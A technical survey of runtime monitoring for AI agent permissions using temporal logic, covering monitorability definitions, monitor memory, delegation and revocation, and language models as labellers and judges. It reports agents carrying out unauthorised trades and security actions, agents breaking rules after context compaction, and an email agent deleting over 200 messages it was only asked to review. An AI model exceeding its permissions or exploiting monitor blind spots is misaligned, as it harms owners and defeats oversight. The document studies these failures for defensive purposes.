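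Amara and colleagues prove a rule that an author can apply to a formula of metric temporal logic by hand. A monitor can detect every violation if each *until* without a time limit lies inside an odd number of negations. To apply the rule, the author rewrites "eventually *p*" as "true until *p*" and "always *p*" as "¬(true until ¬*p*)". The rule about freezes becomes

¬(true until (*f* ∧ ¬(true until *e*)))

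The formula fails the test because the outer *until* is inside one negation but the inner one is inside two. If the inner *until* has a limit of 14 days, it no longer counts and the formula passes. Passing guarantees that violations are detectable, but a formula that fails may also have detectable violations, because it may be equivalent to one that passes.

A company that wants to hold anyone to a restoration duty therefore has to set a deadline. This changes the policy as well as the notation, because a 20-day freeze that was acceptable under the original rule is a breach under the new one. If nobody can predict how long freezes will need to last, the company could require someone to either lift or renew each freeze within 14 days. Even a deadline doesn't guarantee that the freeze will end, because a program can block an unlawful write but can't make a manager lift the freeze.

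### What researchers mean by "monitorable"

Researchers use "monitorable" for several different guarantees. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system whose three events are failure, success and recovery. The rule is that failure never occurs and success eventually does. This rule is monitorable in the sense of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, because after any finite trace, a failure would show that the rule had been broken. Other researchers count only safety properties as monitorable, and this rule isn't one, because an endless run of recoveries breaks it but no finite part of that run is enough to detect the violation.

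The maintenance agent's rules raise the same problem if the company joins them in one formula:

always (*w* → (¬*r* since *g*)) ∧ always (*f* → eventually *e*)

This formula is monitorable under Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's definition because, after any trace, a revocation followed by an unauthorised write would permanently violate it. But the monitor can't detect a freeze that nobody lifts. A company that tested its whole rulebook as one formula could find it monitorable without learning that one of its clauses goes unchecked. It is safer to test each clause separately and ask whether it is a safety property.

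*A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) gives an extreme example of this weakness. A property counts as monitorable if some sequence of events, occurring at any point, would settle whether the property holds, even if that sequence never occurs in practice. Suppose a rule applies to text encoded in seven-bit ASCII, which has 33 non-printable characters. A monitor that waits for one of those characters and then reports an error would meet the definition while checking almost nothing of interest.

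Another disagreement goes back to the first formal definition of monitorability, which Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks gave in 2006. It defines when a property is monitorable after a particular trace. Later researchers needed a definition for the property itself, and some required a verdict to be reachable after every trace, others after at least one. Aceto and colleagues illustrate the difference with the rule "success occurs before any failure, or recovery happens infinitely often". A run that begins with a success satisfies the rule, but if it begins with a failure, no verdict can ever be reached. The rule is therefore monitorable only on the "at least one" reading. Aceto and colleagues think this reading is closer to what Pnueli and Zaks intended, although the "every trace" reading is more common.

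The "at least one" reading works badly for rulebooks, because combining two monitorable rules can produce one that isn't. An example by Amjad and colleagues carries over to freezes:

- The agent's first action is a backup, or every freeze is eventually lifted.
- The agent's first action is not a backup, or every freeze is eventually lifted.

The agent's first action can be enough to satisfy either rule alone. Together, the rules are equivalent to requiring that every freeze is eventually lifted, and a monitor can never reach a verdict on that requirement while the agent is running.

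Aceto and colleagues also write that frequently cited definitions "contain serious errors", but the error they demonstrate is narrower than that suggests. Yliès Falcone and colleagues had claimed that one of their definitions covers exactly the safety properties, the co-safety properties and their union. The definition also admits "success occurs infinitely often", which is neither a safety nor a co-safety property. This error doesn't affect the definitions based on Pnueli and Zaks. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) reports that Falcone and colleagues had earlier corrected another claim, that the monitorable properties are exactly the Boolean combinations of safety and co-safety properties. Those combinations are all monitorable, but so is the joint formula about writes and freezes, which isn't one of them.

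Aceto and colleagues suggest stating what a monitor guarantees instead of arguing over whether a rule is "monitorable". A monitor may guarantee only that its verdicts are never wrong, which holds even if it never reports anything. It may guarantee a verdict on at least one run, or that a verdict is still possible at every point in a run. Other monitors detect every violation of the rule, or every run that satisfies it. For a prohibition, a company needs a monitor that detects every violation.

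### How hard it is to find out

The difficulty of deciding whether a property is monitorable depends on how someone has written it down. The usual alternative to a formula is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if it can pass through a marked state infinitely often. In the table, PSPACE means memory polynomial in the length of the input, and EXPSPACE means exponential memory. "Complete" means that the problem is solvable within that limit and is as hard as any other that is. Diekert and colleagues give these results:

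| Question | Büchi automaton | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a safety property? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Is it a liveness property? | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Is it monitorable? | PSPACE-complete | At least as hard as PSPACE, at most EXPSPACE |

Bauer shows that monitorability can be decided in polynomial time if the automaton is deterministic, meaning that each step leads to only one next state. For LTL formulas, the exact complexity is open. A formula can be exponentially shorter than any equivalent automaton, so translating it into an automaton and testing that can take exponential memory.

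Bauer claimed to prove that polynomial memory is enough for LTL too, which would have settled the question. The proof relied on an older result that polynomial memory is enough to recognise LTL liveness properties. Diekert and colleagues showed that this result is wrong, which leaves a gap in Bauer's proof but doesn't refute the conclusion. Bollig's 2026 notes still give the same upper and lower bounds.

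The gap makes little difference to a company writing permissions. It is more useful to know whether a clause is a safety property, and the complexity of deciding this is known. Permission formulas are also usually short, so a program can build the monitor and search it for an undecided state from which no final verdict is reachable.

### Partial monitors and provisional verdicts

A rule that isn't monitorable can still have violations worth catching. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) replaces such a rule with two approximations. The strictest safety property that the rule implies produces exactly the rule's "violated" verdicts, and the loosest co-safety property that implies the rule produces exactly its "satisfied" verdicts. Running both also shows when neither verdict is reachable any more, so the monitor can stop.

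A rule might require that the agent either start in trial mode and eventually pass a review, or start in live mode and have every freeze eventually lifted. This rule has the same structure as an example in the paper.

| Trace so far | Monitor's report |
|---|---|
| Starts in neither mode | Violated |
| Starts in trial mode and passes a review | Satisfied |
| Starts in trial mode, no review yet | Undecided, and can only become satisfied |
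| Starts in live mode | Give up |

An ordinary three-valued monitor would report "undecided" in the last two cases. The extra information takes little time to compute while the agent is running. In tests on more than 100,000 randomly generated formulas, checking each event took about 0.001 milliseconds. However, the time needed to build the monitor grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

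The approximations also show why testing with a monitor can't reveal some mistakes in a formula. Writing the maintenance agent's future form with *until* instead of *weak until* wrongly requires a new grant after every revocation. The strictest safety approximation of this faulty formula is the correct formula with *weak until*, and neither formula is ever satisfied for good, so a three-valued monitor gives the same verdict on both at every step of the run.

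Other mistakes are easier to catch beforehand. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, classify properties by whether a monitor can detect only violations, only satisfactions, both, or sometimes neither. One of their examples requires a software component to receive a notification before it unregisters. If the rule begins with "always", a monitor can detect only violations. Without "always", the rule applies only to the first step, and a monitor can detect either outcome. Someone who meant to write a permanent prohibition would have reason to recheck the formula if they learned that a monitor could report it as satisfied. This check is useful because leaving out "always" was the most common writing error in the surveys by Greenman and colleagues. It wouldn't catch every omission, because a monitor can detect only violations of both "always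 (*r* → ¬*w*)" and "always (*r* → always ¬*w*)".

Chen and colleagues' tool, Monic, correctly classified 97 standard LTL patterns and six further formulas. The same analysis applies to individual states of a monitor. A company with 20 agents and 200 databases might run 4,000 copies of one monitor, and it can delete any copy that can no longer reach a verdict.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart instead defined a version of LTL with four verdicts. It keeps "violated" and "satisfied" but splits "undecided" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated", depending on whether the rule would hold if the run ended now. On the run with the 20-day freeze, "every freeze is eventually lifted" is presumably violated on day 4 and presumably satisfied on day 6. It is presumably violated again from day 30 until someone lifts the freeze on day 50. Every property gets a verdict, but the provisional verdicts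 can change indefinitely, and Amjad and colleagues note that they come with no guarantee of soundness. They would suit a dashboard of open duties, where "presumably violated" means that a freeze is still in place, but would be a poor basis for blaming anyone, since every freeze makes the rule presumably violated on its first day.

### When the assignment has a known end

The maintenance agent stops after 90 days, so its completed trace is finite. In finite-trace semantics, every formula is either true or false of a completed trace. If the monitor can observe the end, it can give a final verdict on any property, as Aceto and colleagues note. On day 90, "Every freeze is eventually lifted" is violated if a freeze is still in force and satisfied otherwise. The monitor can report the ban on unauthorised writes as satisfied only at the end. The end is also the first point at which the formula with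 the mistaken *until* can get a different verdict from the correct one.

The end of the assignment can serve as the deadline for a restoration duty, but it usually comes late. If a freeze starts on day 5 and nobody lifts it, the monitor can't report a final verdict until day 90. The company would still want the 14-day limit, but the formula has to excuse freezes whose 14 days extend beyond the end of the assignment. For example, if a freeze starts on day 80 and is still in force on day 90, the manager has until day 94 to lift it, but "eventually[0,14] *e*" is false because the trace ends without an *e*.

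A known end date can also let a monitor reach a verdict earlier. Suppose the agent must file three reports at least 30 days apart during a 90-day run. If it has filed none by the end of day 30, the earliest possible dates are days 31, 61 and 91. The last is after the run ends, so a monitor that takes the end date into account can report a violation on day 31. Without an end date, the rule would still be undecided.

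Other facts about the agent's surroundings can help in the same way. Bollig defines monitorability relative to a model of the system, so only the continuations that the system could produce matter. If the company allows just one freeze per assignment, "every freeze is eventually lifted" is permanently satisfied once that freeze is lifted. But these verdicts depend on the assumptions being true. If someone permits a second freeze after the monitor has reported a final verdict, that verdict may turn out to be false.

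The end date is an assumption of this kind. If the company extends the assignment on day 88, verdicts that assumed it would end on day 90 may no longer be right. The agent might also crash on day 60, and from the trace alone this could look like an agent with nothing to do. Aceto and colleagues show that if a run can end at any moment without a signal, a monitor that must recognise every satisfaction and every violation can handle only rules that every run keeps or every run breaks. Such a monitor would need a verdict even for a run with no steps, and because verdicts are permanent, that verdict would apply to every longer run. A company that wants end-of-assignment verdicts should therefore record the end as an explicit event on the trace, whether the agent finishes its work, crashes or is taken off the assignment early.

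## What the monitor must remember

Whether the maintenance agent may write depends only on its latest unrevoked grant and on whether a freeze is in force, so a monitor can keep these two facts up to date and discard everything else. Saving the whole trace and rereading it at every new step would take far more work. An agent that takes one step a second takes about 7.8 million steps in 90 days, and the monitor would have read about 30 trillion steps by the end of the assignment. The monitor needs more memory when rules mention many users and files, and more still when agents can pass their authority on.

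### Two bits and a date

A monitor can update *since* one step at a time. "*p* since *q*" holds now if *q* is true now, or if *p* is true now and "*p* since *q*" held at the previous step. For the maintenance agent, this gives two update rules:

granted now = *g* ∨ (¬*r* ∧ granted before)

frozen now = *f* ∨ (¬*e* ∧ frozen before)

Both values start as false, and the agent may write when "granted" is true and "frozen" is false.

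*Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (2013) uses this method in a monitor for the Android kernel. The monitor keeps two arrays of true-or-false values, one for the previous step and one for the current step. Each array has one entry per subformula, which is any part of the rule that is itself a formula. Without its time limit and the opening "always", the write rule has 12 subformulas, so the two arrays take 24 bits. The monitor only has to carry the values of "granted" and "frozen" from one step to the next, because it can compute the other ten from those two and the current events.

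For the seven-day limit, the monitor replaces the "granted" bit with the day of the latest unrevoked grant.

| Step | Day | Event | Stored grant | Frozen? | May the agent write? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | *w* | None | No | No |
| 2 | 2 | *g* | Day 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | *w* | Day 2 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | *f* | Day 2 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 5 | *w* | Day 2 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 6 | *e* | Day 2 | No | Yes |
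| 7 | 7 | *w* | Day 2 | No | Yes |
| 8 | 10 | *w* | Day 2 | No | No, the grant is eight days old |
| 9 | 11 | *g* | Day 11 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 12 | *r* | None | No | No |

The monitor needs to store only the date of the latest unrevoked grant, because a grant takes effect immediately. If any unrevoked grant is less than seven days old, the latest one is too. Suppose the company adds a cooling-off period, so that a grant counts only from when it is three days old until it is seven days old, and a manager issues grants on days 1 and 5. Only the older grant counts on day 6, but it has expired by day 8, when only the newer one counts. The monitor now has to store the date of every unrevoked grant from the last seven days.

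### Rewriting the rule

Formula progression works on rules about the future. After each step, the monitor replaces the formula with whatever the rest of the trace must still satisfy. "Always *p*" requires *p* now and "always *p*" from the next step on. "Eventually *p*" is satisfied if *p* is true now and otherwise carries over unchanged. Alamdari and colleagues use this method in their monitoring algorithm, TRAC.

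The future form of the write rule consists of the *ban*, "¬*w* weak-until *g*", and the *standing rule*, "always ((*r* ∧ ¬*g*) → ban)". The monitor starts with both.

| Step | Event | What the rest of the trace must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Ban ∧ standing rule |
| 1 | *g* | Standing rule |
| 2 | *w* | Standing rule |
| 3 | *r* | Ban ∧ standing rule |
| 4 | – | Ban ∧ standing rule |
| 5 | *w* | False: the agent has broken the rule |

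A person can read the current formula and see what the agent must do next. TRAC saves a step as evidence only if it changed the formula. Here it would save the grant, the revocation and the last write, which together explain the violation.

The formula can grow, however. If a manager revokes the permission twice in a row, plain rewriting produces "ban ∧ ban ∧ standing rule", and each further revocation adds another "ban". The program has to remove duplicates, which is easy when they are identical but harder when they are written differently and mean the same thing.

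Progression also needs a way to continue after a violation, since a formula that has become false stays false. Alamdari and colleagues have a version of TRAC that resets for this purpose. After a write during a freeze, a monitor that restarts from the original rule, "always ((*f* ∧ ¬*e*) → (¬*w* weak-until *e*))", has no record of the current freeze and would miss a second write on the same day. Restarting from the formula as it stood just before the violation avoids this. The update rules for *since* don't have this problem, because a violation leaves the stored values unchanged.

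### Compiling the rule to an automaton

The usual alternative is to compile the rule into a monitor in advance. In Bollig's notes, such a monitor is a Moore machine, which has a finite set of states, a table that gives the next state for each state and input, and an output for each state. The write rule without its time limit needs five states: four for the combinations of "granted" and "frozen", and one for a violation. Each step takes one table lookup.

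The table can become very large. A rule with 20 independent *since* operators needs 20 stored bits, but an automaton for it needs over a million states, one for each combination of those bits. Time limits make this worse. To enforce a seven-day limit to the second, an automaton with no clock would need separate states for each of the 604,800 possible ages of a grant, whereas a monitor with a clock can store the time of the grant instead.

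| Method | What the monitor stores | Size | Adding a rule during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating past formulas | One bit per *since*, and dates for time limits | Proportional to the rule, apart from the dates | Add the new rule's bits |
| Progression | The rewritten formula | Can grow unless the program simplifies it | Add the new formula |
| Automaton | The current state and a fixed table | Up to 2ᵏ states for *k* bits | Recompile, or run a second automaton |

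According to Alamdari and colleagues, one advantage of progression is that a company can add or remove rules without recompiling an automaton. The advantage is modest, because the company could also compile the new rule separately and run the two automata side by side.

### Changing a rule without the old log

A company that changes a rule during the run can replay the log under the new rule, but only if it has kept the log. In *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026) ask when the old monitor's stored values are enough to apply the new rule without the log. They study monitors that store separate values for each part of a formula, as most practical tools do.

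Whether a new rule can take over from an old one depends on which histories the old monitor treats as the same. Two stored states are equivalent if no future events could make the monitor's verdicts differ, and the test checks this for each part of the formula. The rule can change if any two histories that are equivalent for the old monitor are also equivalent for the new one. For example, a deadline can shrink from 30 days to 15, since the old monitor already tracks the time elapsed. But a monitor for a rule that is always true stores nothing, so no useful rule can take over from it.

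By this test, the company can shorten its grants from seven days to three during a run. Extending them from three days to seven isn't safe, because a monitor with a three-day limit may already have discarded a five-day-old grant.

The two meanings of restoration are a harder case. Suppose the company's rule lets old grants revive after a freeze, and it now wants freezes to cancel them. Consider these two histories:

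- A grant on day 3, then a freeze from day 4 to day 5.
- A freeze from day 1 to day 2, then a grant on day 3.

In both histories, the monitor's stored values on day 6 are a grant from day 3 and no freeze. Under the new rule the agent may write only after the second history, so the monitor can't switch to that rule. The opposite change also fails, because a monitor for the cancellation rule discards the grant when the freeze starts and then has no grant to restore. A company that might change its rule should keep the log, or at least store the day of the last freeze.

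A program can decide whether a given change is possible, but the worst cases take a lot of computation. Hublet and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for past LTL and EXPSPACE-complete when rules have time limits in whole units. When time is continuous, no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the computation.

### Users, files and time windows

When rules mention particular agents and databases, each stored bit becomes a table. Instead of a single "granted" bit, the monitor keeps a row for each agent-database pair with a live grant, along with the date. A company with 20 agents and 200 databases needs at most 4,000 rows, no matter how many grants its managers issue. If only the manager who issued a grant can revoke it, each row must also record the manager, and with five managers the maximum rises to 20,000.

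*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes how MonPoly does this. It evaluates a formula from its smallest parts upwards, stores the intermediate results as finite tables and updates them at each step. It therefore rejects formulas that would need an infinite table. For example, it rejects "No manager has granted *a* access to *d*", because this is true of infinitely many names that nobody has ever used. It accepts "Agent *a* writes to *d*, and no manager has granted *a* access to *d*", because the write limits which names matter. Operators that refer to the future need a time limit, and MonPoly delays its answer until it has read the relevant events.

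Some rules require the monitor to store one row per event. In an example from Basin and colleagues, no user may withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days. Alice breaks the rule by withdrawing $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60 without breaking it, because the withdrawals are 40 days apart. A running total for each user wouldn't be enough, since the monitor also needs the date and amount of each withdrawal to subtract it when it leaves the 30-day window. A limit on how much data an agent may export in a month would work the same way, and the storage needed would depend on how often the agent exports.

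A rule with no time limit may require a table that keeps growing. If an agent must not open any file that someone has ever marked confidential, the monitor must keep every marked file in the table. Basin and colleagues proved in 2008, under an additional restriction, that the memory their method uses is at most polynomial in the amount of data seen so far. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a rule without variables, which needs only a small, fixed number of bits.

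Measured memory use is often low. In *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022), MonPoly used about 4 to 5 megabytes on rules without individual data, and raising their time bounds from 10 to 1,000 made no difference. On a first-order rule in *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020), its peak memory was 20, 31 and 165 megabytes in three simulations. In *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019), MonPoly's running time hardly changed with the time limits on most rules. The same paper also constructs a bad case, in which an event that MonPoly has to store for a timed operator occurs very often. Tool calls are much more frequent than grants, so limits on how often an agent acts will usually take more memory and time to monitor than limits on how long a grant lasts.

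The largest test used two years of Google logs, which contained more than 26 billion events and took up 0.4 terabytes. An earlier study of Nokia phone data had about one-hundredth as many events. Basin and colleagues split the Google logs into slices and ran a separate copy of MonPoly on each. The company's write rule would suit this method because whether a write is allowed depends only on the grants and revocations for one agent and one database, and on the freezes, which every slice would have to include. The Google study checked stored logs, so it shows that the method can handle the volume but not that a single monitor could keep up with such a stream live.

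There is much less evidence for language-model agents. Kekatos and colleagues used an unmodified copy of MonPoly to check 18 traces of tool calls against rules with time windows, such as an authorisation that expires. MonPoly found violations at the same six points as their own monitor. But the traces had only 32 time points in total, too few to test memory over months.

### When current access is not enough

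So far, managers have granted permissions directly to the agent. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) proves that when agents can pass permissions on and people can revoke grants, it isn't enough to store who has access at the moment, or even who could have received it from whom.

Suppose the company grants write access to a lead agent, which passes it on to the maintenance agent. The maintenance agent then gets a second grant, from the lead agent in history A and from the company in history B.

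| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Company → lead, lead → maintenance (twice) | Company → lead, lead → maintenance, company → maintenance |
| Who may write now? | Both agents | Both agents |
| May the maintenance agent write after the company revokes the lead agent's grant? | No | Yes |

Before the revocation, who has access and who is connected to whom by a chain of grants are the same in both histories. A monitor that stored only these facts would have to give the same answer for both after the revocation, and it would be wrong about one of them.

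Choi and colleagues make this precise with a model that has one root, here the company, and *N* other holders. There are *r* separate rights, such as reading and writing. A holder has a right if a chain of grants for that right leads to it from the root. Anyone with a right may use it, grant it to others and revoke grants they made. For a history *h*, let

ρ(*h*) = {*z* : every operation in *h* followed by *z* is valid}

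where *z* is any finite sequence of later grants, revocations and uses. Two histories are equivalent if ρ is the same for both. Histories A and B are not equivalent, because "the company revokes the lead agent's grant, then the maintenance agent writes" is in ρ(B) but not in ρ(A).

A monitor that never makes a mistake needs exactly one state for each class of equivalent histories. If it used the same state for two histories that were not equivalent, it would give the same answer after both for some future that is valid after only one. No further states are necessary, because the class determines every later answer. This is a standard theorem about automata, due to John Myhill and Anil Nerode, and Hublet and colleagues use the same idea for changes of policy. Choi and colleagues add a count of the classes.

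### How many histories look the same

The proof starts with a chain of grants, from the root to holder 1, from holder 1 to holder 2, and so on up to holder *N*, which connects everyone in the chain to everyone after them. We can then add any selection of shortcuts, which are grants that skip at least one place, such as one from the root to holder 2. Shortcuts don't change who is connected to whom. There are *N*(*N* + 1)/2 possible forward grants, and *N* of them form the chain, which leaves *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts.

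Each shortcut still affects some possible future. To test for a shortcut from holder *i* to holder *j*, let everyone else who comes before *j* revoke any grant they made to *j*. They can all do this, because the chain up to *j* − 1 is intact. Then let *j* try to use the right. The attempt is valid only if the shortcut exists. Any two different selections of shortcuts therefore give different answers to at least one such test. One pattern of connections can hide at least

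2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

distinct states. Histories A and B are the smallest case, with two holders and one possible shortcut.

With 10 holders there are 45 shortcuts and 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, states. The monitor can tell these states apart with 45 bits, which fit in six bytes. The result limits which information a company can throw away, but keeping that information takes little storage.

An exact monitor needs more memory if access can be revoked. Without revocation, access never ends, so one bit for each holder and right is enough, or *rN* bits for *N* holders and *r* rights. Revocation makes the requirement grow in proportion to *rN*². For 10 holders and one right, that is about 100 bits instead of 10. The order of growth is the same whether revoking a grant deletes the grants that depended on it or only suspends them, restoring them if their issuer regains access.

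A company can reduce the requirement by limiting how many grantors each holder may have at once. With at most Δ grantors, it grows in proportion to

*rN*Δ log₂(e*N*/Δ)

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. If each of 1,000 holders may have only one grantor, the monitor can store that grantor's number in 10 bits, or 10,000 bits in total for one right, compared with about a million when there is no limit. The price is that nobody can have a backup. In history B, the maintenance agent keeps its access because it has two grantors, and a limit of one would have ruled that out.

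Choi and colleagues also prove a limit for monitors that may sometimes be wrong. Suppose each of the 45 shortcuts is present or absent at random, and someone asks about one of them after the monitor has made its summary. If the summary holds only half of the 45 bits, at least 11 percent of the answers will be wrong on average. Further computation on the summary can't lower this limit, but rereading the original records can.

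### Testing language models on matched pairs

The benchmark in *ResidualAuth* turns such histories into pairs of test cases. The two cases in a pair have the same current permissions, connections, later revocation and request, but opposite correct answers. In one example, an administrator lets a manager post to a channel, and the manager passes this permission on to an agent. The agent then receives a second grant, from the administrator in one case and from the manager in the other. After 27 uneventful entries, the administrator revokes the manager's grant, and the agent asks to post. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly, so a model that always refuses scores zero and random guessing scores 25 percent on average.

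Four open-weight models each answered 16 pairs. In one condition, they received an extract of events that a fixed program produced, limited to 256 tokens (word fragments). In another, they also received the correct decision from a trusted record. In a third, they received a placebo in the same format as the decision, computed without access to the record.

| Model | Extract alone | Extract and placebo | Extract and trusted decision |
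|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Ministral 3 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The high scores show only that the models could follow a decision someone had already made for them, not that they could work out the permission themselves. The low scores don't prove poor reasoning either, because an extract may omit the event that distinguishes the two cases. In a separate test of GPT-5.6, the two extracts in each of the 32 pairs were identical, so no method could have used them to tell the cases apart, and the model got no pairs right. With the full history and no supplied decision, it got 30 of the 32 right.

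In a further test, Qwen and Gemma scored 94 and 88 out of 96 pairs with an exact record of the grants, but only 57 and 61 with memories they had written themselves.

The theorem counts the states of an exact monitor under particular rules, which include no expiry dates and treat each right separately. It doesn't establish how much a language model can remember or how long its context must be. A limit of 256 tokens is different from the limit on information in the theorem about errors, because a text's length doesn't determine whether it contains the few bits that matter. As GPT-5.6's result with the full history illustrates, a model may do well when it has the relevant events.

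The information can also be kept outside the model. In another experiment, Qwen proposed eight unauthorised actions in 128 cases when its decisions took effect directly, and all eight went through. In a separate run of 128 cases, a program checked each proposal against a trusted record of the grants and blocked all eight unauthorised actions that Qwen proposed. Qwen didn't get a single pair right in either run, so the protection came entirely from the record and the program.

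## What language models can recognise and remember

A monitor can keep an exact record of permissions only if it receives every grant, revocation and freeze. When an agent is built on a language model, some of these events arrive as ordinary text, such as an email that ends a project. A company could use a language model to recognise single events in that text, to judge a whole history against a rule, or to remember which permissions are in force. Models recognise simple actions well but make many more mistakes when they judge long histories or track changing permissions.

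### Recognising single events

TRAC, Alamdari and colleagues' monitoring system, divides the work between a labeller and an ordinary program. The labeller reads the agent's inputs and outputs and lists the propositions that are true at each step. The program then updates the formulas by progression and reports any violation. The labeller can use the whole conversation so far, because a message such as "Yes, go ahead" is a grant only if the message before it asked for one.

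Six language models served as labellers in three simulated environments.

| Environment | Agent's task | One of the rules | Labelling accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | Deliver 20 packages | Load package 1 at most once | 77–79% |
| TextWorld | Cook a meal | Take the knife only if you use it within four steps | 87–99% |
| ScienceWorld | Take a measurement with a thermometer | Measure substance B's temperature before boxing it | 98–99% |

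The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 87 percent in TextWorld, and the other five scored at least 98 percent. Model size made almost no difference in Trucks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 percent and Qwen 77. Alamdari and colleagues call language models highly effective labellers, a description that fits the results in two of the three environments.

Average accuracy can also hide the most important errors. If a log contains one revocation in every 200 steps, a labeller that never reports a revocation is still right 99.5 percent of the time about whether a step is a revocation.

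### How one missed revocation spreads

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound, meaning that its final verdicts are never wrong. The theorem assumes a labeller that never assigns a wrong proposition or omits a relevant one. If the maintenance agent may write only when "¬*r* since *g*" holds, and the labeller misses a revocation, TRAC would treat the permission as still in force.

| Step | What happened | What the labeller recorded | Correct verdict on the write | Monitor's verdict |
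|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *g* | *g* | | |
| 2 | *w* | *w* | Lawful | Lawful |
| 3 | *r* | – | | |
| 4 | *w* | *w* | Violation | Lawful |
| 5 | *w* | *w* | Violation | Lawful |
| 6 | *w* | *w* | Violation | Lawful |

The program applies the rule correctly, but to an incorrect trace. Its verdicts stay wrong until the labeller records another revocation or a manager issues a new grant. A missed write, by comparison, affects only the verdict on that write. Because of the seven-day limit, the monitor will stop accepting writes a week after the grant even if the labeller never records the revocation.

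Small error rates add up over a long assignment. Suppose managers issue 40 grants, revocations and freeze notices in 90 days, and the labeller recognises each with 98 percent accuracy. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 40 right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent. The labeller may also report grants that never happened. If the agent takes one step a second and the labeller makes this error once in 10,000 steps, it would report about 780 false grants over the 90 days.

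TRAC can restart a rule after a violation, but this doesn't help with a missed revocation, because the monitor reports no violation and so never restarts the rule.

### Judging a whole history

A company could skip the formulas and give a language model the log, the rules in English and an instruction to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared such "judges" with TRAC over 40 runs. Some judges received only the log and the rules, some also received examples of compliance and violation, and some received the examples plus the correct propositions for every step. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of reported results that are right) and recall (the share of true results that the method finds):

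F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

TRAC with a language model as labeller scored highest, and even small labellers beat the largest judges. Giving the judges the correct propositions did not reliably improve their scores, so they apparently struggled mainly with order and timing rather than with recognising events.

The scoring may exaggerate TRAC's lead. The "correct" answers came from the same program, which ran on perfect labels and restarted each rule after a violation. One ScienceWorld rule forbids looking around twice in a row. If the agent looks around three times, the program reports the second look, restarts the rule and accepts the third. A judge that reports the second and the third would lose points, even though it followed the rule as written.

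A further experiment avoids this problem, because each trace had a single right answer. Every step described a random animal, shape, colour and number, which made labelling trivial and kept models from guessing what usually follows what. The simple rule was

eventually (*A* ∧ next eventually *B*)

which means that *A* must occur and *B* must occur at some later step. Half of the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Alamdari and colleagues varied the gap between *A* and *B* from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 and fell almost to the level of guessing, while the strongest models tested stayed accurate. On a complex rule with 16 acceptable sequences of events, accuracy fell with distance for the strongest models as well. It also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, and as each step contained more facts. Rewriting the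 rules in precise English, with or without the LTL formula, did not reliably help.

These models had to work without tools. A model that can write and run a short program could avoid much of the difficulty, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest testing this.

Newer models have done well on some permission histories and badly on others. GPT-5.6 did well with the full histories of grants from Choi and colleagues. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro complete histories of changing permissions, followed by requests to act. The models carried out none of the 72 unauthorised purchases, but they carried out 25 of the 192 unauthorised trades (13 percent) and 43 of the 128 unauthorised cybersecurity actions (34 percent).

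### Predicting and preventing violations

Another version of TRAC tries to stop violations before they happen. At each step it samples several possible continuations of the next three steps and checks them against the formulas. The share that contain a violation is the estimated risk. If two of five sampled continuations include a write during a freeze, the estimate is 40 percent. When the estimate reaches a threshold, the program intervenes in one of three ways:

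- It samples five candidate actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder to the prompt, stating in English what the agent must still do to satisfy the rule.
- It takes the next action from a copy of the model whose prompt contains the rules but not the task.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in each environment. The agents broke some rules even though they already received the rules at every step. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance. The reductions varied in size and did not eliminate violations.

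Prediction adds little to a ban on writing, because a program can check the proposed write directly. It is more useful for the knife rule, where taking the knife creates a duty that the agent may later fail to meet. Three steps' warning would rarely be enough for a duty with a 14-day deadline.

### Rules that disappear from a summary

An agent that works for weeks produces more text than a model can read at once, so the software around the model replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Cerruti and colleagues report that in February 2026, compaction removed an instruction telling an email agent to confirm with its owner before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that its owner had only asked it to review.

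In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how often this kind of loss leads to a violation. In each test, the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did some routine work, and then received a request that would break the rule. Across seven models and nine tasks, no agent broke the rule while the full conversation was in view. After one compaction, 30 percent broke it, compared with 47 percent of agents that had never received the rule.

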